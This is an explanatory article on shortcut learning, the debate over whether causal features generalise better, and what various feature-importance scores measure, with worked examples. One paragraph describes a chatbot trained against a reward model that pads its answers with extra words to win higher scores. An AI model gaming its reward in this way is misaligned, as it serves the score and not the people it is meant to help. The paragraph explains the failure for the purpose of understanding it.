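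More training data can reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) used ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose colour predicts the label in training but misleads in the test. With 500 training images, an ordinary network scored 69% on the test and a network that saw only grey images scored 82%. With 2,000 images, the scores were 90% and 93%. This is probably because a digit's shape is enough to identify it, so the best possible prediction does not need the colour. The ink around skin lesions is a harder case because it can carry information that the rest of the image lacks.

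### Do larger networks rely more on spurious features?

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues studied this question with two image datasets in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (2020). In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, blonde hair is much more common among women than men. The researchers measured the error for each combination of label and spurious attribute, such as blonde men, and reported the highest.

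They trained the models with reweighting, which counts rare groups more heavily so that every group has the same total influence on the loss. Larger models had lower average error but a higher error in the worst group:

| Data | Best small model, worst-group error | Models large enough to fit every training case |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 25.6% | Above 60% |
| Waterbirds | 26.6% | 42.4% at best |
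| Simulated data | 28.5% | About 55% |

Sagawa and colleagues explain this by the number of cases a model has to memorise. A small model cannot memorise the heavily weighted minority, so it has to use features that work for both the minority and the majority. A large model can fit every case in many ways, and training tends to find a solution that memorises few cases.

In the simulated data, the spurious attribute matched the label in 90% of 3,000 cases, so a model that used only the spurious features would have to memorise about 300 exceptions. The core features were noisy, and the best rule based on them alone gets about 16% of cases wrong, so a model that used only those would have to memorise about 480. The shortcut therefore requires less memorisation. With equal-sized groups, the shortcut would require memorising about 1,500 cases, and larger models did better on the worst group than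 small ones.

This does not mean that small models are generally safer. Without reweighting, worst-group error was poor at every model size. When Sagawa and colleagues discarded most of the majority cases instead of reweighting, large models did much better on the worst group. A large model trained on less than 5% of the data did about as well as a small model trained on all of it.

### Language and reward models

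D'Amour and colleagues also looked for gender stereotypes in BERT, a language model from 2018. They trained five copies from scratch and then adapted each one 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. To measure stereotyping, they checked whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a woman is walking" or to "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. The correlation between these ratings and the share of women in each profession in the United States ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the 100 models, although all had similar accuracy on the main task. The models shared an architecture and training text, so the spread came from differences in random seeds.

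Newer models that answer questions about images also learn shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two such models, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on sets with a growing share of questions where a familiar association gives the wrong answer. Accuracy rose on types of misleading association absent from the fine-tuning data. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell, which suggests the models had answered some of them correctly by using shortcuts.

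Reward models can learn shortcuts too. A reward model predicts which of two answers people will prefer, and developers use its scores to train a chatbot. Suppose the longer answer wins 70% of comparisons, mostly because longer answers contain more useful detail. A reward model that only counted words would then agree with people 70% of the time. But training a chatbot for high scores changes the answers, and adding words is easier than adding useful detail. Length may then stop predicting preference because the chatbot was rewarded for it. This training intervenes on the features, so a non-causal association that worked for scoring existing answers can fail as soon as training begins.

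### X-ray models that learned the hospital

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Shortcuts can fail badly under such a shift, as they did in models that read chest X-rays from the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt the kind of model that several groups had reported as highly accurate at detecting the disease.

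The training data made a shortcut almost inevitable. The 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 came from one American hospital, while the 408 with COVID-19 came from scientific articles and websites. Any visible difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly, so a model could classify every image by recognising its source, without using any information from the lungs.

The model did well on held-out images from the same two sources, but it lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained a model on the Spanish images. They expected fewer shortcuts because the patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same region, but this model failed in a similar way on the first data set. The Spanish images of patients without COVID-19 came from a single hospital, while those of patients with COVID-19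 came from several hospitals and a different period.

The models' saliency maps, which show which parts of an image contribute most to a prediction, sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the image and the small letters that mark a patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between sources. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the letters between two images, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose for the image that received the style common among positive cases, and fell for the other. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Moving the collarbones to the top edge of the image also raised the predicted odds, probably because the model had learned how each source positioned its patients.

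They also tested other explanations for the loss in performance. A small network and a logistic regression lost as much as the original model, which fits Sagawa's finding that model size makes little difference without reweighting. The loss remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

Testing at a second hospital does not expose every shortcut. The networks could recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-rays passed from front to back or back to front, even in the other data set. If sex or X-ray direction is associated with COVID-19 in both places, it will raise the external score too. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of the disease, though they did not measure that share directly.

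Later work suggests that careful data collection helps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* checked COVID-19 image datasets for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. It found both differences in COVIDx, a public dataset compiled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* notes that the problem also affects other diseases and other kinds of model, and that adding data does not necessarily solve it.

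A model's performance on a new device can be unpredictable even when the original test set includes several devices. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The copies performed similarly on four familiar types of camera. On a fifth type, absent from training, accuracy varied more between copies, and two copies that differed only in their random seed gave noticeably different risk estimates.

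### When a non-causal feature still helps

A non-causal association can also survive a change of setting, and dropping it then costs accuracy. A simulation by Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, makes it possible to work out when this happens. In a simplified version with one causal feature x and one non-causal feature r, the outcome follows

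y = ax + s · r + noise

Here s is the strength of the association between r and the outcome. Let x, r and the noise be independent, with r and the noise each having variance 1, and let s = 1 in the training data. A model with all features learns to predict ax + r, and a model with only the causal feature predicts ax. In a new setting their mean squared errors are 1 + (s − 1)² and 1 + s²:

| Strength s in the new setting | All features | Causal feature only |
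|---|---|---|
| 1 (unchanged) | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 (halved) | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0 (gone) | 2 | 1 |
| −1 (reversed) | 5 | 2 |

The model with all features performs better as long as more than half of the association remains. Machlanski and colleagues found the same reversal when they compared s = 1 with s = −1 in their own simulation.

The argument for using only causes is known as invariant prediction. If the data include all of an outcome's direct causes, and the process that produces the outcome from them stays the same, then the relation between those causes and the outcome also stays the same, however the other variables change. A model restricted to the causes therefore has the smallest worst-case error when shifts in the features can be arbitrarily large. It may not have the smallest error under the milder shifts that usually occur in practice.

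### All features against causal features

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024), Nastl and Hardt tested the argument on 16 prediction tasks about health, work, education, benefits and politics. Each data set contained several domains, such as different groups of people, so they could train models on some domains and test them on another.

The causal features were chosen using published research and expert advice. A feature counted as causal only if it almost certainly affected the outcome and it was hard to argue that the outcome affected the feature. A broader "arguably causal" group added features that plausibly affected the outcome and those where causation might run both ways. For diabetes, the causal features were sex, education, marital status and former smoking. The broader group included obesity and diet, which affect diabetes but which people may also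 change after a diagnosis. High blood pressure and heart disease counted as effects of diabetes.

Nastl and Hardt trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison, including boosted trees, neural networks and methods designed to find invariant relations. In all 16 tasks, the best models using all features were the most accurate in the training domains and in the new one, within statistical error. Models using the arguably causal features came next, and those using only the strictly causal features came last. Models using all features also lost less accuracy between the training domains and the new one than models using causal features, and the difference was significant in seven tasks.

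Adding features caused by the outcome improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks that had them. The methods designed for invariance did no better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features.

Part of the difference arises because the strict selection kept so little information. For predicting death in hospital, only 5 of 7,491 features counted as causal. In seven tasks, models with causal features did little more than predict the most common outcome for everybody. But the broader selection kept far more features and still did not beat the full set. Another 468,000 models were trained to test whether a few misclassified features could explain the result. Neither removing single features from the causal set nor picking 500 random subsets for each task produced a subset that clearly beat the full set, except for a few in one task. That task was to predict whether a student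 would answer a question correctly, and accuracy improved when the model was not given the skill the question tested, even though that skill is almost certainly a cause.

Nastl and Hardt question whether the assumptions of invariant prediction hold in data like these, not the theory itself. They point out that causal effects vary between places. For example, smaller classes improved teaching results in Tennessee but much less in California. They also suggest that two domains may contain similar kinds of cases in different proportions, in which case a model that predicts well for each kind does well in both.

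### Replies from advocates of invariant prediction

Machlanski and colleagues looked at how much each feature's relation to the outcome changed between domains in three of the tasks where causal features had done worst. The relation changed most for many of the features labelled causal, including place of birth and race in the income task, and hardly changed for many non-causal features. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that the labels were wrong or that there were hidden confounders, so the comparison did not test the theory under its own assumptions. That is a fair defence of the theory, but the theory remains difficult to apply in practice, since Nastl and Hardt had used the best available knowledge to choose the features.

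Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, attribute the result to hidden confounders whose distribution differs between domains. For example, eligibility rules for food stamps vary between American states, so the same household can have a different chance of receiving them in another state. The relation between the known causes and the outcome can therefore change from state to state. A non-causal feature that carries information about the hidden confounder can then improve predictions in a new domain.

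The slides for a later version, by Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, in *When Shifts Happen*, compare the same three feature groups in new domains. Group DRO trains for low error in the worst group, while IRM and VREx look for relations that hold across all training domains:

| Method | Causal | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
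| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
| VREx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

The strictly causal features did worst with every method. The broader causal group slightly outperformed the full set with three of the five methods, so limiting a model to a broad set of causal features may be only a small disadvantage.

Other critics question the benchmarks. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many popular tests contain no shift that would make a spurious association harmful, so they cannot show the benefit of avoiding one. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* proposes using tests in which non-causal associations reverse or become much weaker. These are the cases in the lower half of the table for s above.

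Averages over a whole test set can also hide failures. Across many models, higher accuracy on familiar data usually goes with higher accuracy on new data, and some researchers take this as a sign that harmful shortcuts are rare. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched standard test sets for groups of similar examples where this relation breaks down. They found groups, sometimes containing more than half of the test set, on which models that were more accurate on familiar data were less accurate. Because the researchers searched specifically for such groups, their results show that harmful shortcuts exist in these benchmarks, but not how often a model will encounter them in use.

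Causal knowledge may be most useful when combined with a few labelled cases from the new setting. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that predicts skin cancer from its causes and symptoms and is then used in a population with a different skin tone. One symptom may look different in that population while another stays the same. An analyst who does not know whether the second symptom is stable can train one model with it and one without, then use the labelled cases to choose between them.

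For linear regression, the number of labelled cases needed to pick the better of two models is provably proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between their errors in the new population. Halving the difference therefore doubles the number of cases. Large shifts tend to produce large differences, which a small sample can detect. When the difference is too small for the sample, no method can reliably pick the better model.

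## What does each importance score measure?

Shah and colleagues tested which features their networks used by scrambling a feature's values and checking whether accuracy fell. Permutation importance, a common importance score, works the same way. Scores often give different rankings of the same model's features because each measures a different quantity.

A small example shows how far apart they can be. Let X1 and X2 be standard normal features with a correlation of 0.9, and let the outcome be

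Y = X1 + ε

where the noise ε has mean 0 and variance σ² and is independent of both features. The model is f(x1, x2) = x1. This is the best possible prediction, its mean squared error is σ², and it never uses X2.

In *xplainfi*, Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) distinguish three things a score can describe: one fitted model, the learning algorithm that produced it, and the best possible predictor for the whole population. Here the fitted model is the best possible predictor, so differences between the scores do not come from a poor fit.

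### Shuffling a feature

Permutation importance compares a model's loss before and after shuffling one feature's values across cases. Let X̃ⱼ be the shuffled version of feature j, X₋ⱼ all the other features, and L the loss:

PFIⱼ = E[L(Y, f(X̃ⱼ, X₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, f(X))]

The score measures how much worse the unchanged model would predict if each case had another case's value of feature j.

After we shuffle X1, the model predicts X̃1, and its error is X1 + ε − X̃1. These three terms are independent and have variances 1, σ² and 1, so the mean squared error is 2 + σ². Subtracting the mean squared error before shuffling, σ², gives X1 a permutation importance of 2. Shuffling X2 does not change the predictions, so X2 has a permutation importance of 0.

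The variance of X1 counts twice because shuffling replaces useful information with misleading information. If we replaced X1 with its mean for every observation, the error would rise by only 1.

Shuffling can also create combinations of features that rarely occur, such as X1 = 2 with X2 = −2. Conditional permutation importance avoids this by drawing each new value of feature j from its distribution among cases with the same values of the other features. It measures how much worse the model would predict if feature j kept only the information that the other features already contain.

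For a given X2, X1 is normal with mean 0.9 · X2 and variance 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The true value and the new value are two independent draws from this distribution, so their difference has variance 0.19 + 0.19 = 0.38. The conditional permutation importance of X1 is therefore 0.38, and that of X2 is again 0.

Scores for a real model differ somewhat from these ideal values. Burk and colleagues simulated 5,000 cases with Y = 2 · X1 + X3 + noise, and a correlation of 0.8 between X1 and X2, which had no effect on Y. For the best predictor, X1 would have a permutation importance of 8 and a conditional importance of 2.88. Random forests gave 6.67 and 3.06. The permutation importance of X2 was 0.15 instead of 0, so the forests made some use of it.

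In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) recommend calculating such scores on cases the model did not see in training. On the training data, even random noise can appear important, because the model may have fitted it.

### Leaving a feature out

Leave-one-out importance, or LOCO, compares the model with one trained without feature j, written f₋ⱼ:

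LOCOⱼ = E[L(Y, f₋ⱼ(X₋ⱼ))] − E[L(Y, f(X))]

LOCO shows how much accuracy we would lose if we had never recorded the feature. Without X1, the best prediction of Y is 0.9 · X2. The error is X1 − 0.9 · X2 + ε, which has variance 0.19 + σ², so the LOCO of X1 is 0.19. Leaving out X2 doesn't increase the error, so its LOCO is 0.

Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, give a general formula for linear models:

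LOCOⱼ = βⱼ² · E[(Xⱼ − E[Xⱼ | X₋ⱼ])²]

In a linear model, a feature's LOCO score is its squared coefficient times the part of its variance that the other features cannot predict. A feature with a large coefficient can have a score near zero if another feature is almost a copy of it.

The conditional permutation importance of X1 is exactly twice its LOCO. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (Du, Roeder and Wasserman, 2025) shows that, for the best predictor and squared error, both scores depend on how much the best prediction still varies once the other features are known. LOCO compares the prediction with its average given the other features, while conditional permutation compares it with the prediction for a random draw of X1 given those features, which doubles the expected squared difference. The paper's definition halves the conditional score so that the two agree. *Measuring Variable Importance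 via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) warns that conditional permutation can substantially understate the importance of highly correlated features because it depends on this remaining variation.

Marginal importance measures how well each feature predicts by itself. *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) defines it as how much more accurate a model with only feature j is than one that predicts the same number for everybody. This is 1 for X1 and 0.9² = 0.81 for X2. So X2 is a very good predictor by itself, even though it adds nothing to a model that already has X1.

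### Dividing the credit

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its members. To apply them to features, an analyst first chooses a value function v(S), which states how much a set of features S achieves. The features then join the set one at a time. The Shapley value of feature j is the average increase in v when j joins, over all possible orders:

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] · [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

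Here p is the number of features, and the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain j.

Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, use explained variance as the value function, with the best predictor for each set. In our example, v is 0 with no features, 1 with X1 alone, 0.81 with X2 alone and 1 with both. There are only two orders:

| Order | X1 adds | X2 adds |
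|---|---|---|
| X1, then X2 | 1 | 0 |
| X2, then X1 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
| Average | 0.595 | 0.405 |

For any correlation ρ, the shares are 1 − ρ²/2 and ρ²/2. X2 gets 41% of the credit although the model never uses it.

Statisticians disagree about whether this is a fault. Owen and Prieur defend such results with the extreme case in which each of two features exactly determines the other. The outcome is then equally a function of either one, so they argue that equal credit is reasonable. Du and colleagues instead convert correlated features into independent ones, score those, and pass the scores back to the original features. In our example, their method also gives 0.595 and 0.405.

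Cho and Joseph (2026), in *Measuring Variable Importance Using Proportional Inclusive Marginal Effects*, consider it undesirable to give credit to an unused feature. They give the example Y = X1 + X2 + 0.001 · X3, where X1 and X3 have a correlation of 0.9 and X2 is independent of both. X3 barely matters in this equation, but its Shapley value is 20% of the explained variance. They prefer a method that gives some orders of adding features more weight than others, which reduces X3's share to 0.00005%.

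Verdinelli and Wasserman question the use of Shapley values for features more generally. Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that satisfies four axioms about dividing a team's earnings. One axiom requires the shares to add up to the total, and Verdinelli and Wasserman see no clear reason why importance scores should add up this way when features interact. They also ask why a feature's contribution to small, inaccurate models should count at all. LOCO can at least be read directly as a rise in error.

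The result also depends on how the value function treats missing features. SAGE, a Shapley method for whole data sets, keeps the fitted model and averages its predictions over possible values of the missing features. If those values come from cases that match on the known features, the average of f given X2 is 0.9 · X2, and the shares are again 0.595 and 0.405. If the values come from all cases regardless of X2, the average of f is always 0, so X2 contributes nothing and the shares become 1 and 0.

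SHAP divides a single prediction in the same way. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, set v(S) to the expected prediction given the known features:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

For a case with x1 = x2 = 1, the prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0. Knowing only X2 raises the expected prediction to 0.9, so the SHAP value is (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55 for X1 and (0.9 + 0)/2 = 0.45 for X2. The importance score is the average absolute SHAP value over all cases, which is 0.50 for X1 and 0.36 for X2. It measures changes in the predictions, whether or not those changes make them more accurate.

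Causal Shapley values replace the condition X_S = x_S with do(X_S = x_S), so the analyst has to supply a causal graph. If X2 causes X1, setting X2 to 1 raises the expected value of X1 to 0.9, and X2's Shapley value is still 0.45. If X1 causes X2, setting X2 to 1 doesn't change X1, and X2's Shapley value is 0.

### Splits and slopes

Impurity decrease, also called gain, applies only to trees. In a regression tree, the impurity of a group is the variance of its outcomes. A split that divides a group into a left and a right part reduces impurity by

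q · Var(group) − q_L · Var(left) − q_R · Var(right)

where q, q_L and q_R are the shares of all cases in the group and in each part. A feature's score is the total reduction from all splits on that feature, usually averaged over many trees. It shows how much of the fit to the training data came from splits on the feature.

The function f(x1, x2) = x1 is not a tree, but an ordinary tree fitted to our example would split on X1 first, because splitting X1 at zero removes 0.64 of the variance in Y and splitting X2 at zero removes 0.52. Random forests usually consider only a random selection of features at each split, so X2 gets credit whenever X1 is not in the selection. If the two features were identical, the division of credit would depend only on how the algorithm breaks ties (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026, *Null importance*).

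The score also depends on the order of the splits. Lundberg and colleagues compare two trees that predict disease risk from fever and cough, with all four combinations equally common. Tree A predicts 80 for patients with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. Tree B makes the same predictions but adds 10 for anyone with a cough. Cough therefore has a larger effect in tree B, but its impurity decrease is smaller:

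| Feature | Impurity decrease, tree A | Impurity decrease, tree B | Permutation importance, tree A | Permutation importance, tree B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Cough | 800 | 625 | 1,600 | 2,050 |

Tree A splits first on fever, and tree B on cough. The later split gets more credit here because the large jump in risk appears only after the tree has separated patients by the other symptom. Permutation importance does not depend on the order of the splits, and it correctly rises for cough.

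Integrated gradients apply to models with slopes, such as neural networks. The method moves in a straight line from a baseline x′, such as a black image, to the actual case x, and adds up the slope of the prediction along the way:

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xⱼ dα

The resulting attribution measures how much of the change in the prediction between the baseline and the case came through feature j. With a baseline of zero and x1 = x2 = 1, the slope is always 1 for X1 and 0 for X2, so the attributions are 1 and 0. The calculation uses neither the true outcome nor the correlation between the features.

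The slope at the case itself can be misleading. Raskutti and colleagues examined a network's predictions for ten images of a handwritten zero. When the network classified an image correctly, the slopes at that image were close to zero, because the network was already almost certain and small changes made no difference. Using integrated gradients, the researchers still found large slopes between the blank image and the digit.

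### Five meanings of "irrelevant"

Since the scores use different scales, Raskutti and colleagues compare them by what a score of zero should mean. They distinguish five ways in which a feature Xⱼ can be irrelevant:

| Meaning | Xⱼ is irrelevant if | X2 in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Y is independent of Xⱼ | Relevant |
| Conditional | Y is independent of Xⱼ once all other features are known | Irrelevant |
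| Predictive-risk | The best model without Xⱼ has as low a loss as the best model with it | Irrelevant |
| Functional | Changing only xⱼ never changes f(x) | Irrelevant |
| Causal | The distribution of Y is the same whatever value do(Xⱼ = x) sets | Depends on the causal graph |

Predictive-risk irrelevance depends on the chosen loss and on the class of models, such as all linear models or all boosted trees.

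The last row depends on whether X2 causes X1 or X1 causes X2, which the example does not specify. If X2 causes X1, raising X2 by 1 raises Y by 0.9 on average. If X1 causes X2, changing X2 has no effect on Y. The data look the same either way, as with the two schools earlier, so every score in this section is the same except the causal Shapley value, which uses the causal graph as an input.

### When two meanings coincide

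Raskutti and colleagues prove several results showing that, under some conditions, a feature that is irrelevant in one sense must also be irrelevant in another.

Marginal and causal irrelevance coincide when someone assigns the feature's values at random. If a hospital chose each patient's dose by lottery, sicker patients would not tend to get more of the drug, so any association between dose and recovery would be an effect of the dose. The lottery must include every dose of interest, and a given dose must lead to the same outcome for a patient whether the lottery or a doctor chose it.

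Conditional and predictive-risk irrelevance coincide when two requirements hold. The class of models must be rich enough to contain the true distribution of Y given the features, which a class of straight lines often is not. The expected loss must also be lowest only when the whole predicted distribution is correct, as with log loss. Squared error depends only on the predicted mean, so if a feature makes house prices more variable without changing their average, leaving it out does not increase the expected squared error, even though it carries information about prices.

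Functional and conditional irrelevance coincide if Y equals f(X) with no noise, f is reasonably smooth, and the feature still varies over a continuous range when all the others are fixed. They no longer coincide when features are duplicated. If X1 and X2 are always equal and f = (x1 + x2)/2, each feature is conditionally irrelevant because the other contains the same information, but f uses both.

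If a feature is independent of all the others, conditional irrelevance implies marginal irrelevance. The reverse does not hold, as an example with two coins shows.

### Irrelevant alone, decisive together

Suppose X1 and X2 are the results of tossing two fair coins, each coded as 0 or 1, and Y is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. This rule is called exclusive or (XOR). Knowing one result leaves the chance that Y = 1 at 50%, so each coin is marginally irrelevant, but the two results together determine Y exactly.

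For a model that computes XOR perfectly, each coin has the following scores under squared error:

| Score | Value for each coin | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal importance | 0 | One coin does not improve on predicting 0.5 |
| LOCO | 0.25 | Without the coin, the best prediction is 0.5 |
| Permutation importance | 0.5 | After shuffling, half the predictions are wrong |
| Shapley value of explained variance | 0.125 | The coin adds 0 if it comes first and 0.25 if it comes second |

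An analyst who screened features one at a time would discard both coins. A greedy tree has the same problem, because no first split reduces the error. If the tree splits anyway, the coin it splits on first gets an impurity decrease of 0 and the other gets 0.25, although their roles are identical. Averaging can also hide the dependence. The model's average prediction is 0.5 whether we set X1 to 0 or 1, so its partial dependence on X1 is flat.

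Each coin is also causally irrelevant under the definition in the table of meanings, because if someone places X1 heads up and tosses X2, Y is still 1 half the time. But turning over X1 while leaving X2 alone always changes Y. The effect is +1 when X2 shows one side and −1 when it shows the other, so the average effect is zero. Raskutti and colleagues classify the features of an XOR mechanism as causally relevant in their simulation. That classification is consistent with changing one feature while holding the other fixed, but not with their own definition.

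### Which score matches which meaning

A score can fail to match its intended meaning in two ways: an irrelevant feature may get a non-zero score, or a relevant one may get zero. The table assumes unlimited data:

| Score | Intended meaning | Does an irrelevant feature always get zero? | Does zero show that the feature is irrelevant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impurity decrease | None in particular | No | No |
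| Permutation importance | Functional | Yes | Not always |
| Conditional permutation importance | Conditional | Yes | For the best predictor under log loss |
| LOCO | Predictive-risk | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley value of explained variance | Predictive-risk | No | Yes |
| Integrated gradients | Functional, along the path | Yes | No |

Integrated gradients can miss a feature because positive and negative slopes cancel. For f(x) = x(1 − x), with a baseline of 0 and a case at 1, the prediction rises and then falls back to where it started, so the attribution is 0. Shapley values can instead be positive for a feature that adds nothing to the full model. In our example, X2 gets 0.405 because it helps when X1 is missing.

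Permutation importance fits better with the functional methods than with LOCO, because the model stays fixed. Raskutti and colleagues group it with the functional methods in their simulation, though they first mention it alongside LOCO. Ewald and colleagues show that a high permutation importance implies a marginal association only if the feature is independent of the other features once the outcome is known. XOR does not meet this condition, because if we know that the coins differ, seeing one reveals the other.

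Ewald and colleagues used a random forest to predict daily bike rentals from the weather and the date. It explained 90% of the variance in test data. Permutation importance and LOCO both placed temperature, season, humidity and days since the start of 2011 among the six most important features, but ranked them differently. The LOCO results suggest that season and temperature carry information that the other features lack. The permutation results do not show this, because the forest may rely on a feature even if others could replace it.

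### A simulation with ten mechanisms

Raskutti and colleagues tested eleven methods on ten simulated mechanisms. Each data set had 18 features, of which six belonged to the mechanism and twelve were noise. They generated seven data sets per mechanism at each sample size of 50, 500 and 5,000 cases. When a method needed a model to explain, they mostly gave it the true prediction function instead of a fitted model, so that a poor fit would not affect the comparison. LOCO and SAGE still had to estimate the loss from data, mainly with boosted trees, and impurity decrease needed a fitted tree.

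They then calculated how much of each method's total importance went to irrelevant features, under each of the five meanings. The importance scores stayed the same throughout, and only the definition of an irrelevant feature changed. Three of the mechanisms bear directly on causal interpretation:

| Mechanism | Features in question | Relevant in these senses | Irrelevant in these senses |
|---|---|---|---|
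| Proxies | A noisy copy of each cause | Marginal | Conditional, predictive-risk, functional, causal |
| Hidden confounders | All six | Marginal, conditional, predictive-risk, functional | Causal |
| Mediated chains | The first two features in each chain | Marginal, causal | Conditional, predictive-risk, functional |

In the proxy mechanism, three features determined the outcome, and each had a highly correlated copy with no effect. Scoring features by their correlation with the outcome gave the copies high importance. The lasso, a linear regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, gave them none. Knockoffs, which compare each feature with an artificial one that has the same correlations with the other features but no further link to the outcome, gave them little importance. Knockoffs separated causes from copies better as the sample grew, because it is harder to detect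 that a feature is irrelevant given the other features than that it is irrelevant on its own.

These methods worked because the data contained both the causes and the copies. In the confounded mechanism, each feature was a noisy measurement of a hidden variable, and only the hidden variables affected the outcome. Each of the six features therefore improved prediction, even when the other five were known. However a method divided the importance among them, all of it went to features that had no effect on the outcome.

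The chains reverse the problem. Each of two chains had the form

X1 → X2 → X3 → Y

Changing X1 or X2 changes the outcome, but neither adds information once X3 is known. SAGE gave these upstream features more importance than any other method, because they improve predictions whenever X3 is missing from the set of features. MinShap, a variant that uses a feature's smallest contribution to any set instead of its average, gave them no importance.

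Raskutti and colleagues are right to count this against SAGE if the aim is to find features needed for prediction. An analyst looking for causes would prefer the SAGE result, since the upstream features do affect the outcome. But a Shapley value cannot distinguish an upstream cause from a proxy. In our earlier example, X2 gets 0.405 whether it causes X1 or results from it.

When two nearly identical features both entered the prediction function, LOCO gave little importance to either, because the model could predict almost as well with only one of them. The small losses in predictive performance were hard to distinguish from estimation error. Permutation importance and integrated gradients gave both features high scores. LOCO also missed features that acted only in pairs, as in XOR. It can detect them in principle, but the boosted trees did not learn the interactions well enough.

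MinShap missed the paired features for a different reason. It scores a feature by its smallest contribution, which is always zero when the feature has no value without its partner. MinShap also gave every feature in the proxy mechanism a score of zero, including the three real causes. Each cause added little once its copy was known, and taking the minimum of many noisy estimates lowered the score to zero.

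Raskutti and colleagues found similar disagreements in real data. They trained a random forest to distinguish ductal from lobular tumours in 461 samples, using 300 measurements of genes and proteins, and applied twelve importance methods to the problem. Integrated gradients gave high importance to the protein beta-catenin because the predicted probability changed sharply with its level. Knockoffs detected no information in it beyond what the other measurements contained. The lasso and knockoffs gave high importance to one small RNA molecule, although the forest's average prediction hardly changed with its level.

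Many of the 300 measurements were strongly correlated with each other. A typical measurement's strongest correlation with another was 0.72 in absolute value. MinShap gave all 300 an importance of zero, even though the forest classified the two types of tumour much better than chance.

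## How do correlated and noise-cancelling features distort importance scores?

A feature can get a high importance score even if it has no association with the outcome. This happens mainly when features are correlated with each other, as most of the 300 measurements in the tumour data were.

### Shuffling creates impossible cases

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features An Explanation and Alternatives*, give an extreme example of the unrealistic cases that permutation importance creates. If a model's features include sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. The training data contain no pregnant men, so the model has to extrapolate, and its predictions depend on quirks of the algorithm.

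To measure the damage, Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome with known coefficients:

y = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + 0 · x6 + 0.5 · x7 + 0.8 · x8 + 1.2 · x9 + 1.5 · x10 + noise

All ten features were uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. When they were independent, random forests and neural networks ranked them correctly. When x1 and x2 had a correlation of about 0.9, both kinds of model ranked these two above x3, x4 and x5, which have the same coefficient as x1 and x2, and often above x9, which has a larger one. Linear regression ranked the features correctly in both cases, because its permutation importance for a feature with coefficient β is 2β² times the feature's variance, which does not depend on correlations. More data removed the error when the correlation was weak, but only reduced it when the correlation was strong.

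Two small trees show how the error arises. Suppose x1 and x2 range from 0 to 1 and are almost equal in every case, and the outcome is x1. One tree splits at x1 = 0.5 and the other at x2 = 0.5, and each predicts 0.25 below its split and 0.75 above it. The trees agree on almost every real case, so the data give no reason to prefer the first. But if shuffling produces a case with x1 = 0.9 and x2 = 0.1, the first tree predicts 0.75 and the second predicts 0.25. If a forest averages the two trees, shuffling x2 raises its mean squared error from 0.021 to 0.052, even though x2 has no role in the outcome.

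Neural networks have a different problem in the empty regions. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 networks on data of this kind, the predictions varied much more there than near the data, and this variation also increases the error after shuffling. Partial dependence has the same weakness because it also sets one feature to a value and leaves the others unchanged.

### Importance without any association

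Ewald and colleagues prove that a feature can have a high permutation importance even when it is independent of the outcome. Let Y and X1 be independent standard normal variables, let X2 be an exact copy of X1, and let the model be f(x1, x2) = x1 − x2. The prediction is always 0, which is the best possible prediction of Y from these features, and the mean squared error is 1. After we shuffle X1, the two features no longer cancel, so the prediction has variance 2 and the error rises to 3. X1 therefore has a permutation importance of 2.

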